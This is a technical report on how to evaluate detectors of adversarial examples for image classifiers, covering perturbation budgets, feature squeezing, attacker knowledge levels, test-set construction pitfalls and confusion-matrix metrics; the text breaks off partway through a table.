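# Evaluating detectors of adversarial examples: confusion matrices, thresholds and adaptive attackers

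## What an adversarial-example detector does

An adversarial-example detector is a program that runs beside a classifier and flags inputs that somebody seems to have altered to fool the classifier. Most of the research concerns images. Evaluating a detector differs from evaluating an ordinary classifier because attackers can change their methods in response to the detector.

In this report, a classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. For each image, the network outputs a prediction vector, which contains one probability for each label. The probabilities add up to 1, and the label with the largest probability is the classifier's answer. CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs that researchers use to test many detectors, has ten labels, so a classifier for it outputs vectors with ten entries.

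### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. A clean input is one that nobody has altered for that purpose. The perturbation is the altered image minus the original, pixel by pixel. An attacker may want one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or accept any wrong label (an untargeted attack).

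The word "slightly" needs an exact definition before anyone can count adversarial examples. A person should still be able to recognise the original object, but human perception is hard to model, as Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) point out in *Feature Squeezing*. Researchers therefore use a distance $d$ instead, and allow only altered images whose distance from the original is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Croce and Hein (2020) give the full definition in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. If the classifier correctly labels an image $x$ as $c$, then $z$ is an adversarial example when the classifier does not label $z$ as $c$, $d(x,z) \le \epsilon$, and $z$ is a valid image, with every pixel value inside the permitted range.

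Two choices of the distance $d$ dominate:

$$L_\infty(x,z) = \max_i |z_i - x_i| \qquad\qquad L_2(x,z) = \sqrt{\sum_i (z_i - x_i)^2}$$

The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value, and the $L_2$ distance is ordinary straight-line distance, which combines the changes to all the values. The most common budget below is an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so it consists of 3,072 numbers. Each number runs from 0 to 255, and software usually divides it by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

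Two changes to an image can be almost the same size in $L_2$ and very different sizes in $L_\infty$. Turning one black pixel white and changing nothing else gives an $L_2$ distance of $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8 steps each gives about 1.74. The $L_\infty$ distance is 1 for the first change, the largest possible, and only 0.031 for the second. A budget is therefore meaningless without the name of its distance, and a detector that works on one kind of perturbation may not work on the other.

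The budget is a convention among researchers, and real attackers aren't bound by it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than computing finely tuned perturbations.

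### From input to flag

The pipeline is short. An input arrives and the classifier labels it. The detector then computes a number for the same input, the detector score, where a higher score means more suspicious. Finally the threshold turns the number into a decision: the system flags an input whose score lies above the threshold and passes the rest. (Some detectors produce a number that is low for suspicious inputs. Reversing its sign brings it into line.)

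In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave an existing classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to label the same images. The score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's answer. If the classifier answers "truck" and the verifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.1. If the verifier gives "truck" a probability of only 0.2, the score is 0.8. The researchers set a separate threshold for each label so that about 5% of clean inputs exceed it.

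The operator decides what to do after the detector flags an input. Xu and colleagues mention alerting the user, or sending an autonomous drone back to base. A flag doesn't supply the right label. In their review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) distinguish detectors from defences in the narrow sense, which try to give an altered image the same label as the original. A detector only has to decide whether the image is adversarial.

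### Families of detector

One kind of detector is a second network trained to tell clean examples from adversarial ones. Its input may be the image itself or the classifier's hidden activations, the intermediate numbers that the classifier computes on the way to its answer. In *GraphRectify* (2026), also by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, a small network takes activations from several stages of the classifier and learns to output 0 for clean and 1 for adversarial. If the classifier is replaced, the activations change in number and in distribution, so a detector that uses them may no longer work. Strictly, then, test results for such a detector apply to the detector and its classifier together.

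A second family computes statistics of hidden activations, without necessarily training another network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes and then attacks one such method, kernel density estimation. It compares an input's activations in the classifier's last hidden layer with those of training images that carry the label the classifier assigned to the input. If the input's activations are far from all of theirs, the input is suspicious. The hope is that an altered picture of a truck, even if classified as a ship, won't produce quite the same activations as real ships.

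The third family looks for disagreement between predictions, typically the classifier's prediction on an input and its prediction on a simplified copy.

These families overlap. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector for vision-language models, which match pictures with text. The detector measures how strongly an image matches each of a fixed set of text prompts, summarizes the results as statistics, and passes those to a small trained network. For evaluation, it probably matters more whether the builder used adversarial examples at all, which is the main division in the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues. A detector trained on examples of particular attacks may recognize little besides those attacks. One trained only on clean images can't fail in that way, though it may still miss an attack that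 leaves the image looking ordinary by its measure.

### Feature squeezing, worked through

Feature squeezing belongs to the third family, and its score is simple enough to compute by hand. Xu and colleagues make a simplified ("squeezed") copy of the input, run the classifier on both versions, and add up the differences between the two prediction vectors:

$$\text{score}(x) = \lVert g(x) - g(x_{\text{squeezed}}) \rVert_1 = \sum_k \left| g_k(x) - g_k(x_{\text{squeezed}}) \right|$$

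Here $g_k(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to label $k$. This sum of absolute differences is the $L_1$ distance. It is 0 when the two vectors are identical. It reaches its maximum of 2 when the classifier gives probability 1 to one label the first time and to a different label the second time, because the first label's probability falls by 1 and the other's rises by 1.

One way to squeeze is to round the colours. Using 4 bits per colour value instead of 8 leaves only 16 levels, spaced 17 steps apart on the scale from 0 to 255. If a value sits exactly on a level and moves by 8 steps, it rounds back to where it was, which removes the perturbation in that pixel. But a value near the midpoint between two levels can cross it, and then rounding makes the change bigger. Squeezing therefore removes much of a small perturbation, but not always all of it. Another squeezer, median smoothing,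 replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which works well against attacks that change a few pixels a lot.

Some invented numbers, with three labels (truck, ship, frog), show what the score does:

| Input | Prediction on the original | Prediction on the squeezed copy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean truck | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.85, 0.12, 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Altered truck; squeezing undoes the attack | 0.05, 0.93, 0.02 | 0.88, 0.09, 0.03 | 1.68 |
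| Altered truck; the attack survives squeezing | 0.05, 0.93, 0.02 | 0.10, 0.88, 0.02 | 0.10 |

The last row shows the detector's weakness. The classifier is wrong in the same way about both versions, so the score is the same as for the clean truck. An attacker who knows about the squeezing will aim for this result.

No single squeezer suits every attack, so Xu and colleagues run several and keep the highest score. They note that this can raise the number of false alarms, because the highest score on a clean image comes from whichever squeezer damages it most. Their threshold for the combined detector was about 1.14 on CIFAR-10 and 1.21 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs with 1,000 labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it was 0.0029. The score has the same formula and range in all three cases, but a threshold is meaningful only for the data used to set it. The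 MNIST threshold is nearly 400 times smaller than the CIFAR-10 one, presumably because squeezing a black-and-white digit hardly disturbs a classifier that is already almost certain.

### Attacks and attackers

Four attacks recur in the literature. They rely mostly on the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the classifier's error.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step in the direction of the gradient. It is cheap and weak. Carlini and Wagner accept it as a first check and nothing more.
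- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and returns to the budget whenever a step leaves it. It is the standard test, and a fairly strong one, but Croce and Hein found that a badly chosen step size can make it fail and so make a defence look better than it is.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that produces the wrong label. It is strong and slow: Xu and colleagues needed about ten seconds per CIFAR-10 image for one version, against 0.02 seconds for FGSM.
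- AutoAttack runs four attacks in combination, two of them improved forms of PGD, with no settings for the user to get wrong. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a program to assemble combinations of attacks. These did at least as well as the existing combinations on 44 of 45 defences. Even so, researchers still use the established attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack for their vision-language detector in October 2026.

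"Strong" in this list means strong against a classifier, not necessarily hard to detect. In 2017 feature squeezing detected every successful example from the $L_2$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, but only about a fifth of those from FGSM. Carlini-Wagner, the stronger attack, makes smaller perturbations, which squeezing removes most easily.

An attack is much more dangerous when the attacker knows about the detector. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers by what they know of it. The unaware attacker knows nothing about the detector and attacks only the classifier. The attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker can build a similar detector, learn to fool it, and hope that the same inputs fool the real one. The third attacker, who is adaptive in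 the full sense, knows everything, including the parameters, and searches for an input that fools the classifier and the detector together.

These levels are ordered by how much the attacker knows. If a detector misses attacks from someone who doesn't know it exists, there is little point in testing it against better-informed attackers, and a detector that withstands an attacker who knows everything should also withstand one who knows less. Carlini and Wagner therefore consider the middle level informative only when the detector has passed the easiest test and failed the hardest.

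The term "white-box" can be confusing because it means that the attacker has full knowledge without specifying what that knowledge includes. Xu and colleagues begin their evaluation with a "powerful adversary" who has full access to the classifier but doesn't know that the detector, feature squeezing, is in use. That is a white-box attack on the classifier alone. NIST's definition of the term also covers knowledge of the defences. A reader who finds "robust to white-box attacks" in an abstract has to check whether the attacker in the tests knew about the detector.

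An evaluation has to establish how many attacks the detector catches, how many clean inputs it flags, what threshold it uses, and what kind of attacker it faces. None of these is much use alone. For instance, a detector can catch every attack just by flagging every input. A usable result includes all four. On CIFAR-10, with its threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, the verifier in *Learning to Verify* catches about 39% of the PGD examples made by an attacker who has full knowledge of it and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

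## Assembling the clean and adversarial images

An evaluator can only compute a detection rate or a false positive rate on images known to be clean or adversarial. Real attacks are seldom available in useful numbers, so evaluators run an attack program on clean images and combine the results with about as many clean images to make a balanced set. Most of the choices made in building this set affect the final rates. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), who built such sets for altered text in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, noted that researchers rarely discuss these choices in detail and that practice varies from paper to paper.

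### Source images and the classifier's own mistakes

The images an attack starts from, called source images, should come from the classifier's test set, not its training set. A classifier tends to be more certain about its training images, and many detector scores depend on that certainty, so a false positive rate measured on training images will probably be too low for new ones. *AEGIS* (2026), an evaluation on small photographs with 200 labels, uses attacks on training images only to train one component of the detector, and every attack in its test set starts from a test image.

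The classifier must also label the source image correctly, because an image it already gets wrong needs no attack. In *Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances*, Steinberg and Munro (2021) attacked only the 9,195 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that their classifier labelled correctly.

Filtering the adversarial half this way is uncontroversial, but Steinberg and Munro applied the same filter to the clean half, as did *Unity is strength* (2021). This removes the clean images on which a detector is most likely to raise a false alarm. Many detectors look for signs that the classifier's answer is fragile, such as a different answer on a squeezed copy of the image. A blurry truck that the classifier takes for a ship may well show the same signs, even though nobody has altered it.

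Some invented numbers give an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a detector flags 4% of the clean images that the classifier gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. With a classifier that is right 92% of the time, the false positive rate over all clean images is

$$0.92 \times 4\% + 0.08 \times 40\% \approx 6.9\%$$

and the evaluator who filtered the clean half reports 4%. The gap grows as the classifier gets worse. The ImageNet classifier that Xu and colleagues used was right on about 68% of images, and at that accuracy the same detector would flag about 15% of clean inputs.

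Filtering also makes the misclassified images and the adversarial images the same group, provided that the adversarial half contains only successful attacks. A program that detected the classifier's mistakes, with no means of recognizing attacks, would then get a perfect result. An operator might still find it useful to be warned about any unreliable answer, but such a program isn't an attack detector, and a flag on a misclassified clean image is still a false positive. The safest course is to keep misclassified images in the clean half, in their natural proportion, and to report the false positive rate separately for the clean images the classifier gets right and the ones it gets wrong. Yoo and colleagues keep them. If an evaluator leaves them out, the false positive rate in use will be well above the published one, with the extra false positives concentrated on clean images the classifier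 gets wrong.

### Attacks that worked and attacks that failed

Next the evaluator runs the attacks and records the distance, budget and settings for each one. Running time limits the number of images. The slowest attack that Xu and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 took 426 seconds per image, so attacking all 10,000 test images would have taken about seven weeks. They instead used the first 100 correctly classified images from each dataset.

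Not every attack succeeds, so the evaluator has to check each altered image. Attack programs usually output fractional pixel values, but stored images contain whole numbers. The values should be rounded before the check, because rounding can undo a very small perturbation. The check also needs a definition of success. Xu and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful only if the classifier gives the label that the attacker wanted. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) counts any change in the prediction as a success. If an attacker wants a truck to be labelled a frog and it is labelled a ship, the attack fails by the first definition and succeeds by the second. Someone should also look at the images. Xu and colleagues dropped one attack from their MNIST tests because people could no longer recognise the digits it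 produced.

By the definition of an adversarial example, an altered image that the classifier still labels correctly isn't one. The literature nevertheless calls it a "failed adversarial example", and detectors treat it very differently from a successful one. For feature squeezing, Xu and colleagues reported the share of each group that their best detector flagged:

| Dataset | Successful attacks | Failed attacks | Clean images |
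|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.15% | 20.00% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.53% | 22.22% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 85.94% | 25.00% | 8.33% |

The pattern follows from how the score works. If the attack has failed, the classifier says "truck" about the altered image and most likely "truck" again about the squeezed copy, so the two predictions are close. They aren't quite as close as for an untouched picture, because the perturbation has usually shifted some probability towards other labels. (The middle column is rough. The CIFAR-10 figure fits two flagged images out of nine.)

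How much a pooled rate differs from the rate for successes depends on how often the attacks fail. On MNIST, going by the published success rates, about 145 of the 1,000 attacks failed, mainly because FGSM succeeded on only 46% of the digits and another attack did little better. Counting every attacked image as adversarial would give

$$0.855 \times 98.15\% + 0.145 \times 20\% \approx 87\%$$

instead of 98%. On CIFAR-10 only about 27 of 1,100 attacks failed, and pooling would lower the rate by a point and a half. So a weak attack can make this detector look worse than it is, simply because the evaluator is asking it to flag pictures that fooled nobody.

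Researchers disagree about what to do with attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly. Xu and colleagues measured these failures separately, arguing that an alarm on a failed attempt is useful because it gives the operator early warning of an attack, whereas an alarm on a clean image is never useful. Steinberg and Munro kept all the attacked images and labelled them adversarial. This hardly mattered for two of their three attacks, which failed less than 1% of the time. But with FGSM, 21% of the attacked images, or roughly 1,900, still received the right label, which they said needed further work. Yoo and colleagues suggest that a set with failures is harder and may be closer to the real world. That seems right for an attacker who sends dozens of attempts to get one through, but it is less relevant to one who can test attacks privately on a copy of the classifier and send only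 those that work.

The best solution is probably to report both rates separately. If a paper gives only one rate, and FGSM appears to have produced exactly as many adversarial examples as there were source images, those examples probably still include the failed attacks.

Keeping only the successful adversarial images means that they are no longer a random sample. A weak attack succeeds only on images that the classifier was already close to getting wrong. Detection rates for a weak and a strong attack are therefore measured on different images as well as different perturbations, unless the evaluator also compares the rates on the source images for which both attacks succeeded.

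### Adding the clean half

Yoo and colleagues describe two ways to combine clean and attacked inputs. The evaluator can draw two separate groups of source images, attack the first and leave the second clean. Alternatively, the evaluator can draw one group, attack it, and include each adversarial example along with its original.

Taking the clean and adversarial inputs from separate groups lets the evaluator choose any ratio between them. With a single group, the ratio depends on the classifier's accuracy and the attack's success rate. If a classifier gets 92% of 1,000 images right and the attack fools it on 79% of those, the set has 1,000 clean images and about 727 adversarial ones. The imbalance can be much larger. In one of the text experiments, an attack with strict limits on altering the meaning succeeded on about 80 of 1,700 sentences. The evaluator can restore the balance by dropping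 clean inputs at random, but should not drop the misclassified ones first.

Pairing each clean image with its attacked version gives both groups the same mix of subjects. Without pairing, the attacked group might contain more ships and the clean group more frogs, and a trained detector could then do somewhat better just by recognising ships.

A test set can be balanced across attacks and still contain far more adversarial images than clean ones. The test set in *AEGIS* has 10,000 clean images and five attacked versions of each, one per attack. Its six categories are the same size, but five out of six images are adversarial, so a detector that flagged every image would be right 83% of the time. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) uses nine attacks but takes only 200 images from each, which gives it 1,800 adversarial images and 1,800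 clean ones.

Using equal numbers of clean and adversarial images makes a score easy to read, because flagging everything, flagging nothing and tossing a coin are all right 50% of the time. A network trained on equal halves also can't do well by always giving the more common answer. But the one-to-one ratio is the experimenter's choice. As Xu and colleagues point out, real traffic is mostly benign, so a flagged image is less likely to be adversarial there than in a balanced test set. The detection rate and the false positive rate don't depend on the ratio, since the evaluator computes the first from only the adversarial images and the second from only the clean ones.

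A test set with more clean images than attacked ones is more efficient than a balanced one. Clean images take almost no time to obtain, while attacks can take minutes each. False positive rates are also usually small, so measuring them well takes many clean images. An evaluator with 1,000 attacked images and 10,000 clean ones has no reason to discard 9,000 of the clean ones before measuring the false positive rate.

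### Splitting by source image

The evaluator should divide the images into a tuning part for choosing the threshold and a test part for the final measurement, plus a training part if the detector trains on examples. The test images must not have been used for training or tuning. *Unity is strength* has all three parts. The tuning part doesn't have to contain adversarial images. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses adversarial examples to choose what its detector measures, but sets the threshold on a separate group of clean images. It then tests the detector on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

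The data has to be split by source image, not by file. A clean image and its attacked versions are nearly identical, so if some are in the training set and others in the test set, the detector is no longer tested on new images. Steinberg and Munro kept each original with its attacked version when they split their data into 90% for training and 10% for testing. *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* (2022) likewise trains on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with their adversarial versions and tests on the other 2,000 with theirs.

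The harm from a leak depends on how the evaluator chose the clean images. Suppose a set has eleven attacked versions of each of 100 source images, and its clean images are different pictures. If the evaluator shuffles the files and splits them into training and test halves, nearly every source image will appear in both (the chance that all eleven versions of a picture land in the same half is about one in a thousand). A trained detector can then memorize that a particular red truck was always adversarial and classify it correctly in the test without having learned anything about attacks. In a paired set, which has each clean picture and one attacked version of it, memorizing the truck doesn't help and may even mislead the detector, because the truck it saw as adversarial in training reappears in the test as a clean image.

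Xu and colleagues built their adversarial set for CIFAR-10 by running eleven attacks on 100 images, then split the files at random into two halves, so versions of the same image can land in both. This probably did little damage, because their detector learns only a threshold, which they set using only the clean images in the first half. The same split would be a bigger problem for a trained network. They also seem not to have kept a third part of the data for choosing between combinations of squeezers. They compared many combinations by detection rate and reported the best, apparently on the same half of the data, which slightly inflates its detection rate.

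To check for a leak between the training and test sets, the evaluator can redo the split so that all versions of a source image fall in the same set, then retrain the detector. If its score drops noticeably, the original detector was recognising source images it had seen in training.

### Counting independent images

Even a clean split leaves a problem of counting. Xu and colleagues had between 900 and 1,100 adversarial examples per dataset, all made from 100 source images. Eleven versions of one truck carry less information than eleven different trucks, because a picture that is hard for the detector under one attack tends to be hard under the next. Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If a set contains $n$ examples, $m$ from each source, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the detector's results on two versions of the same picture, then the set is worth only

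$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent examples. With $n = 1{,}100$, $m = 11$ and a correlation of 0.3 (an assumed value), this gives 275. For a measured detection rate of 85%, the usual 95% margin of error is then about 4 points either way, instead of the 2 points that 1,100 independent examples would give. If the versions of a picture always stood or fell together, there would be just 100 independent examples and a margin of 7 points.

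An evaluator who doesn't know $\rho$ can resample the source images at random with replacement, include all the versions of each image drawn, and recompute the detection rate. The spread of the rates over thousands of repetitions gives the margin of error.

Rates for a single attack avoid the correlation because each source image appears only once, but they are based on few images. Feature squeezing detected only about a fifth of successful FGSM examples on CIFAR-10, or 10 images out of 48. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 34%. Even 34% is far below the detector's rates against most of the other attacks, so the conclusion that it is weaker against FGSM still holds. However, a sample this small would not show that a rival detector with a rate of 25% was better.

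### Shortcuts

A detector may also separate clean from adversarial images using differences that come from how the evaluator prepared them rather than from the attack. A detector that relies on such a shortcut will fail on attacks that lack those differences.

The best-documented case concerns MNIST. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a detector that uses principal component analysis, which describes images by a list of directions ranked by how much ordinary images vary along each. The detector rescales an image's value on each direction by the usual variation along it, then measures the spread of the values on the low-ranked directions. The spread was often larger for adversarial images.

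Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST and then looked for its cause. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a larger frame, so the pixels along the border are nearly always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 directions lie mostly on the border and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the total variation in clean digits. An ordinary attack changes pixels everywhere and leaves small positive values along the border. Rescaling divides these values by numbers close to zero, which makes them enormous, so the detector was in effect checking whether the border was black.

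On CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. Hendrycks and Gimpel had also tested on CIFAR-10, but with FGSM and a simple iterative attack, whereas Carlini and Wagner used their own, stronger attack. Even on MNIST, an attacker could presumably avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. Success on one dataset and failure on another is a typical sign of a shortcut. Setting the border to zero in both the clean and adversarial images and measuring again would have revealed it.

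Failing to round the attacked images can create an even cruder shortcut. Stored clean images contain only whole-number pixel values, so if the evaluator feeds the attack's fractional output straight to the detector, the detector can separate clean from adversarial images perfectly by checking for fractions. That check would never catch an attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file. Xu et al. and Steinberg and Munro both rounded their attacked images to 256 levels, which also removes this shortcut.

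File formats cause subtler trouble, as Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) found in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*. They studied classifiers that label pictures of faces as real or fake. To detect attacks on these classifiers, they cropped each picture in three ways, recorded how much the outputs of eight classifiers changed, and trained a model on the resulting 24 numbers. On their own test split, the model's AUROC was 0.98, which means that a random adversarial image scored above a random clean one 98% of the time. The model flagged fewer than 0.5% of the unattacked fakes.

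They then ran the detector on the test images of a competition. It wrongly flagged 87% of the images with the heaviest estimated JPEG compression and 7% of the least compressed. When they re-saved twenty real photographs as JPEGs of moderate quality, the 24 numbers changed in almost the same pattern as under attack. Blur and most kinds of noise resembled an attack less closely. The detector was responding largely to something that compression also produces. The first test could not have revealed this, presumably because it included no heavily compressed clean images.

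A general safeguard is to add a third group to the set, made up of clean images with random noise of about the same size as the attack's perturbation. These count as clean, so the detector should pass them. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) introduced this safeguard and reported AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.93 with the noisy images included. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) matches the noise to each adversarial example individually, and argues that a noisy input shouldn't count as an attack because classifiers should tolerate random noise.

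This control catches any detector that responds to every change from an unaltered image. It would have exposed the MNIST detector, because random noise also brightens the border. It would not have helped Kim and colleagues much, because their detector reacted less to noise than to compression, so the evaluator also needs to include whatever ordinary changes the images will undergo in use. The noisy group can be over-filtered too. *Unity is strength* keeps a noisy image only if the classifier still labels it correctly, which again excludes the images most likely to cause false alarms.

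### NeuroTrace: 200 clean and 200 adversarial

*NeuroTrace*, a detector from April 2026, illustrates most of these choices. Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) record which parts of a classifier become active as it processes an input and how they connect, store the record as a graph, and train a second network to tell clean graphs from adversarial ones. For each of six attacks on CIFAR-10, they trained a detector on 800 clean and 800 adversarial graphs and tested it on 200 of each. The small sets are understandable, since extracting one graph took 16 to 21 seconds in their measurements.

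The detectors caught 97.5% to 100% of the adversarial graphs. The published precision implies that each also flagged 4 to 8 of the 200 clean graphs, a false positive rate of 2% to 4%. This is good evidence that the graphs differ between clean inputs and these particular attacks, since chance could not plausibly produce such a separation in 400 graphs.

The test is much weaker evidence about how rare false alarms are. Eight false alarms in 200 clean images are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to nearly 8%. The paper also reports the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, which is between 89% and 99% depending on the attack. But 1% of 200 is two graphs, so one more or one fewer unusual clean image would change the threshold and, with it, the detection rate. Training on all six attacks together gave a detector with no false alarms in the test, but zero out of 200 is still compatible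 with a true rate of about 1.5%, or 15,000 false alarms per million clean inputs.

The splits are "at the input level", so no sample, and therefore no graph, appears in more than one part. It is unclear from the description whether an image and its attacked version count as one input or two, so the two could end up in different parts.

The perturbations were also large, with an $L_\infty$ distance of up to 0.3. That is nearly ten times the common 8/255, and it allows a red value of 120 to become anything from 44 to 196. Ben Hmida and Khan chose this limit to test whether the graphs stay distinguishable under heavy manipulation. But heavier perturbations may well be easier to detect, so the high detection rates at 0.3 can't be assumed to hold for the smaller changes that most other CIFAR-10 evaluations use.

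## Reading the confusion matrix

After the detector scores the images and the threshold turns each score into a decision, every image belongs to one of four groups. The confusion matrix is a table showing how many images are in each group.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | True positive (TP): an attack caught | False negative (FN): an attack missed |
| Clean | False positive (FP): a false alarm | True negative (TN): a clean image left alone |

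Each row gives one rate:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad\qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the detection rate, and 1 − TPR is the miss rate. In the clean row, 1 − FPR is the true negative rate (TNR).

Accuracy is the share of all images that the detector gets right. On a balanced set with $n$ images in each row,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{2n} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{n}+\frac{TN}{n}\right) = \frac{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}}{2}$$

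so accuracy is the mean of the true positive and true negative rates. On an unbalanced set the larger row counts for more, which is why Joosse (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attack Detectors using Formal Verification Methods*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, recommends accuracy for balanced sets.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is another single-number summary. Write 1 for each adversarial image and 0 for each clean one, then 1 for each flag and 0 for each pass. The MCC is the ordinary correlation between the two lists:

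$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

It is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the true labels, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

An invented detector will serve as the running example. Its scores follow a normal curve with mean 0 on clean images and mean 2 on adversarial ones, both with standard deviation 1, and the test set has 1,000 images of each kind. A threshold of 1.0 lies one standard deviation above the clean mean and one below the adversarial mean, so 15.9% of the clean images exceed it and 84.1% of the adversarial ones do. Two higher thresholds give the other rows:

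| Threshold | Caught (TP) | Missed (FN) | False alarms (FP) | Clean passed (TN) | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 841 | 159 | 159 | 841 | 84.1% | 0.68 |
| 1.645 | 639 | 361 | 50 | 950 | 79.5% | 0.62 |
| 2.326 | 372 | 628 | 10 | 990 | 68.1% | 0.46 |

These counts are averages. In a sample of 1,000 adversarial images, the number caught at threshold 1.0 would typically be within about 12 of 841.

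### Which class is "positive"

In the tables above, "positive" means adversarial. Joosse explains this by analogy with medicine, where a positive test means the patient has the disease. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* follows the same convention, though its matrix has the true classes in the rows and Joosse's has them in the columns.

Some papers give the positive label to clean inputs instead of adversarial ones. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, call clean images "positive samples" and label them 1, with −1 for adversarial images. But according to the caption of their results for adversarial images, all the metrics are for the adversarial class. A reader who applied the definition in the text would mistake the recall in the figure for the share of clean images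 classified correctly, when it is the share of adversarial images detected. *Shapes are not enough* (2026), a study of classifiers that sort particle collisions, also labels clean inputs 1 and adversarial ones 0. In one demonstration, it avoids this confusion by reporting the detector's success on each class by name, 57% on adversarial inputs and 79% on clean ones.

Swapping which class is called positive swaps the true positive rate with the true negative rate, and the false positive rate with the miss rate. At threshold 2.326, the running example has a recall of 37% if adversarial images are positive and 99% if clean ones are. Both numbers are correct, but the second makes the detector look much better. Accuracy and the MCC are the same either way, so readers can't detect a switch from them. They can detect it from the raw counts if the paper labels those with the class names.

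### Why accuracy cannot rank thresholds

Of the three thresholds, 1.0 gives the highest accuracy and MCC, and 2.326 gives the lowest. Many operators would still choose 2.326, because at 1.0 the detector flags nearly one clean image in six.

Ranking the thresholds by accuracy assumes that a false alarm is as bad as a miss. Raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.645 avoids 109 false alarms but misses 202 more adversarial inputs, so accuracy falls. The change is still worthwhile if a false alarm is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a miss. Raising the threshold again to 2.326 avoids another 40 false alarms but misses another 267 adversarial inputs, which is worthwhile only if a false alarm is at least 6.7 times as bad. These break-even points hold for equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs. Where attacks are rare, each percentage point of false positive rate affects far more images for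 every attack, so the higher thresholds become worthwhile at much lower ratios.

Carlini and Wagner make the same point about comparing detectors. An accuracy of 60%, they write, can be very useful or entirely useless. On a balanced set, 60% means that the true positive and true negative rates add up to 120%. A detector could reach that by catching 20% of attacks without a single false alarm, or by catching every attack and flagging 80% of clean images. (Their own example of a useful detector combines a *high* detection rate with no false alarms, which isn't possible at 60% accuracy on a balanced set.)

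Carlini and Wagner rebuilt two early detectors, both neural networks trained on adversarial examples, and tested them on CIFAR-10. When the detectors caught 70% of the attacks, they also flagged 40% of the clean images. This gives 65% accuracy on a balanced set, close to the running example's 68% at threshold 2.326. But out of 10,000 clean images, the rebuilt detectors would flag 4,000 and the running example 100. Carlini and Wagner consider the 40% false positive rate alone a failure. They ask researchers to report both the detection rate and the false positive rate, and at least the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, which is 37% for the running example.

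### Which error dominates, and why

The quickest check for a lopsided matrix is to compare the number of flags with the number of adversarial images. The difference between them is also the difference between the two kinds of error:

$$(TP+FP) - (TP+FN) = FP - FN$$

On a balanced set, a detector that flags less than 50% of the images has more missed attacks than false alarms, and one that flags more than 50% has more false alarms than missed attacks. The detector in the running example flags 50% of images at threshold 1.0, 34% at 1.645 and 19% at 2.326. A low share isn't necessarily a fault, since an operator may have wanted few false alarms. A share of 50% doesn't show that a detector is good, because flagging images by coin toss would also flag about half of them.

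Finding the cause takes a second matrix, usually the one from the tuning set. Three kinds of change leave different traces, shown here from a starting threshold of 1.0:

| Change | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Clean passed | Share flagged | Accuracy |
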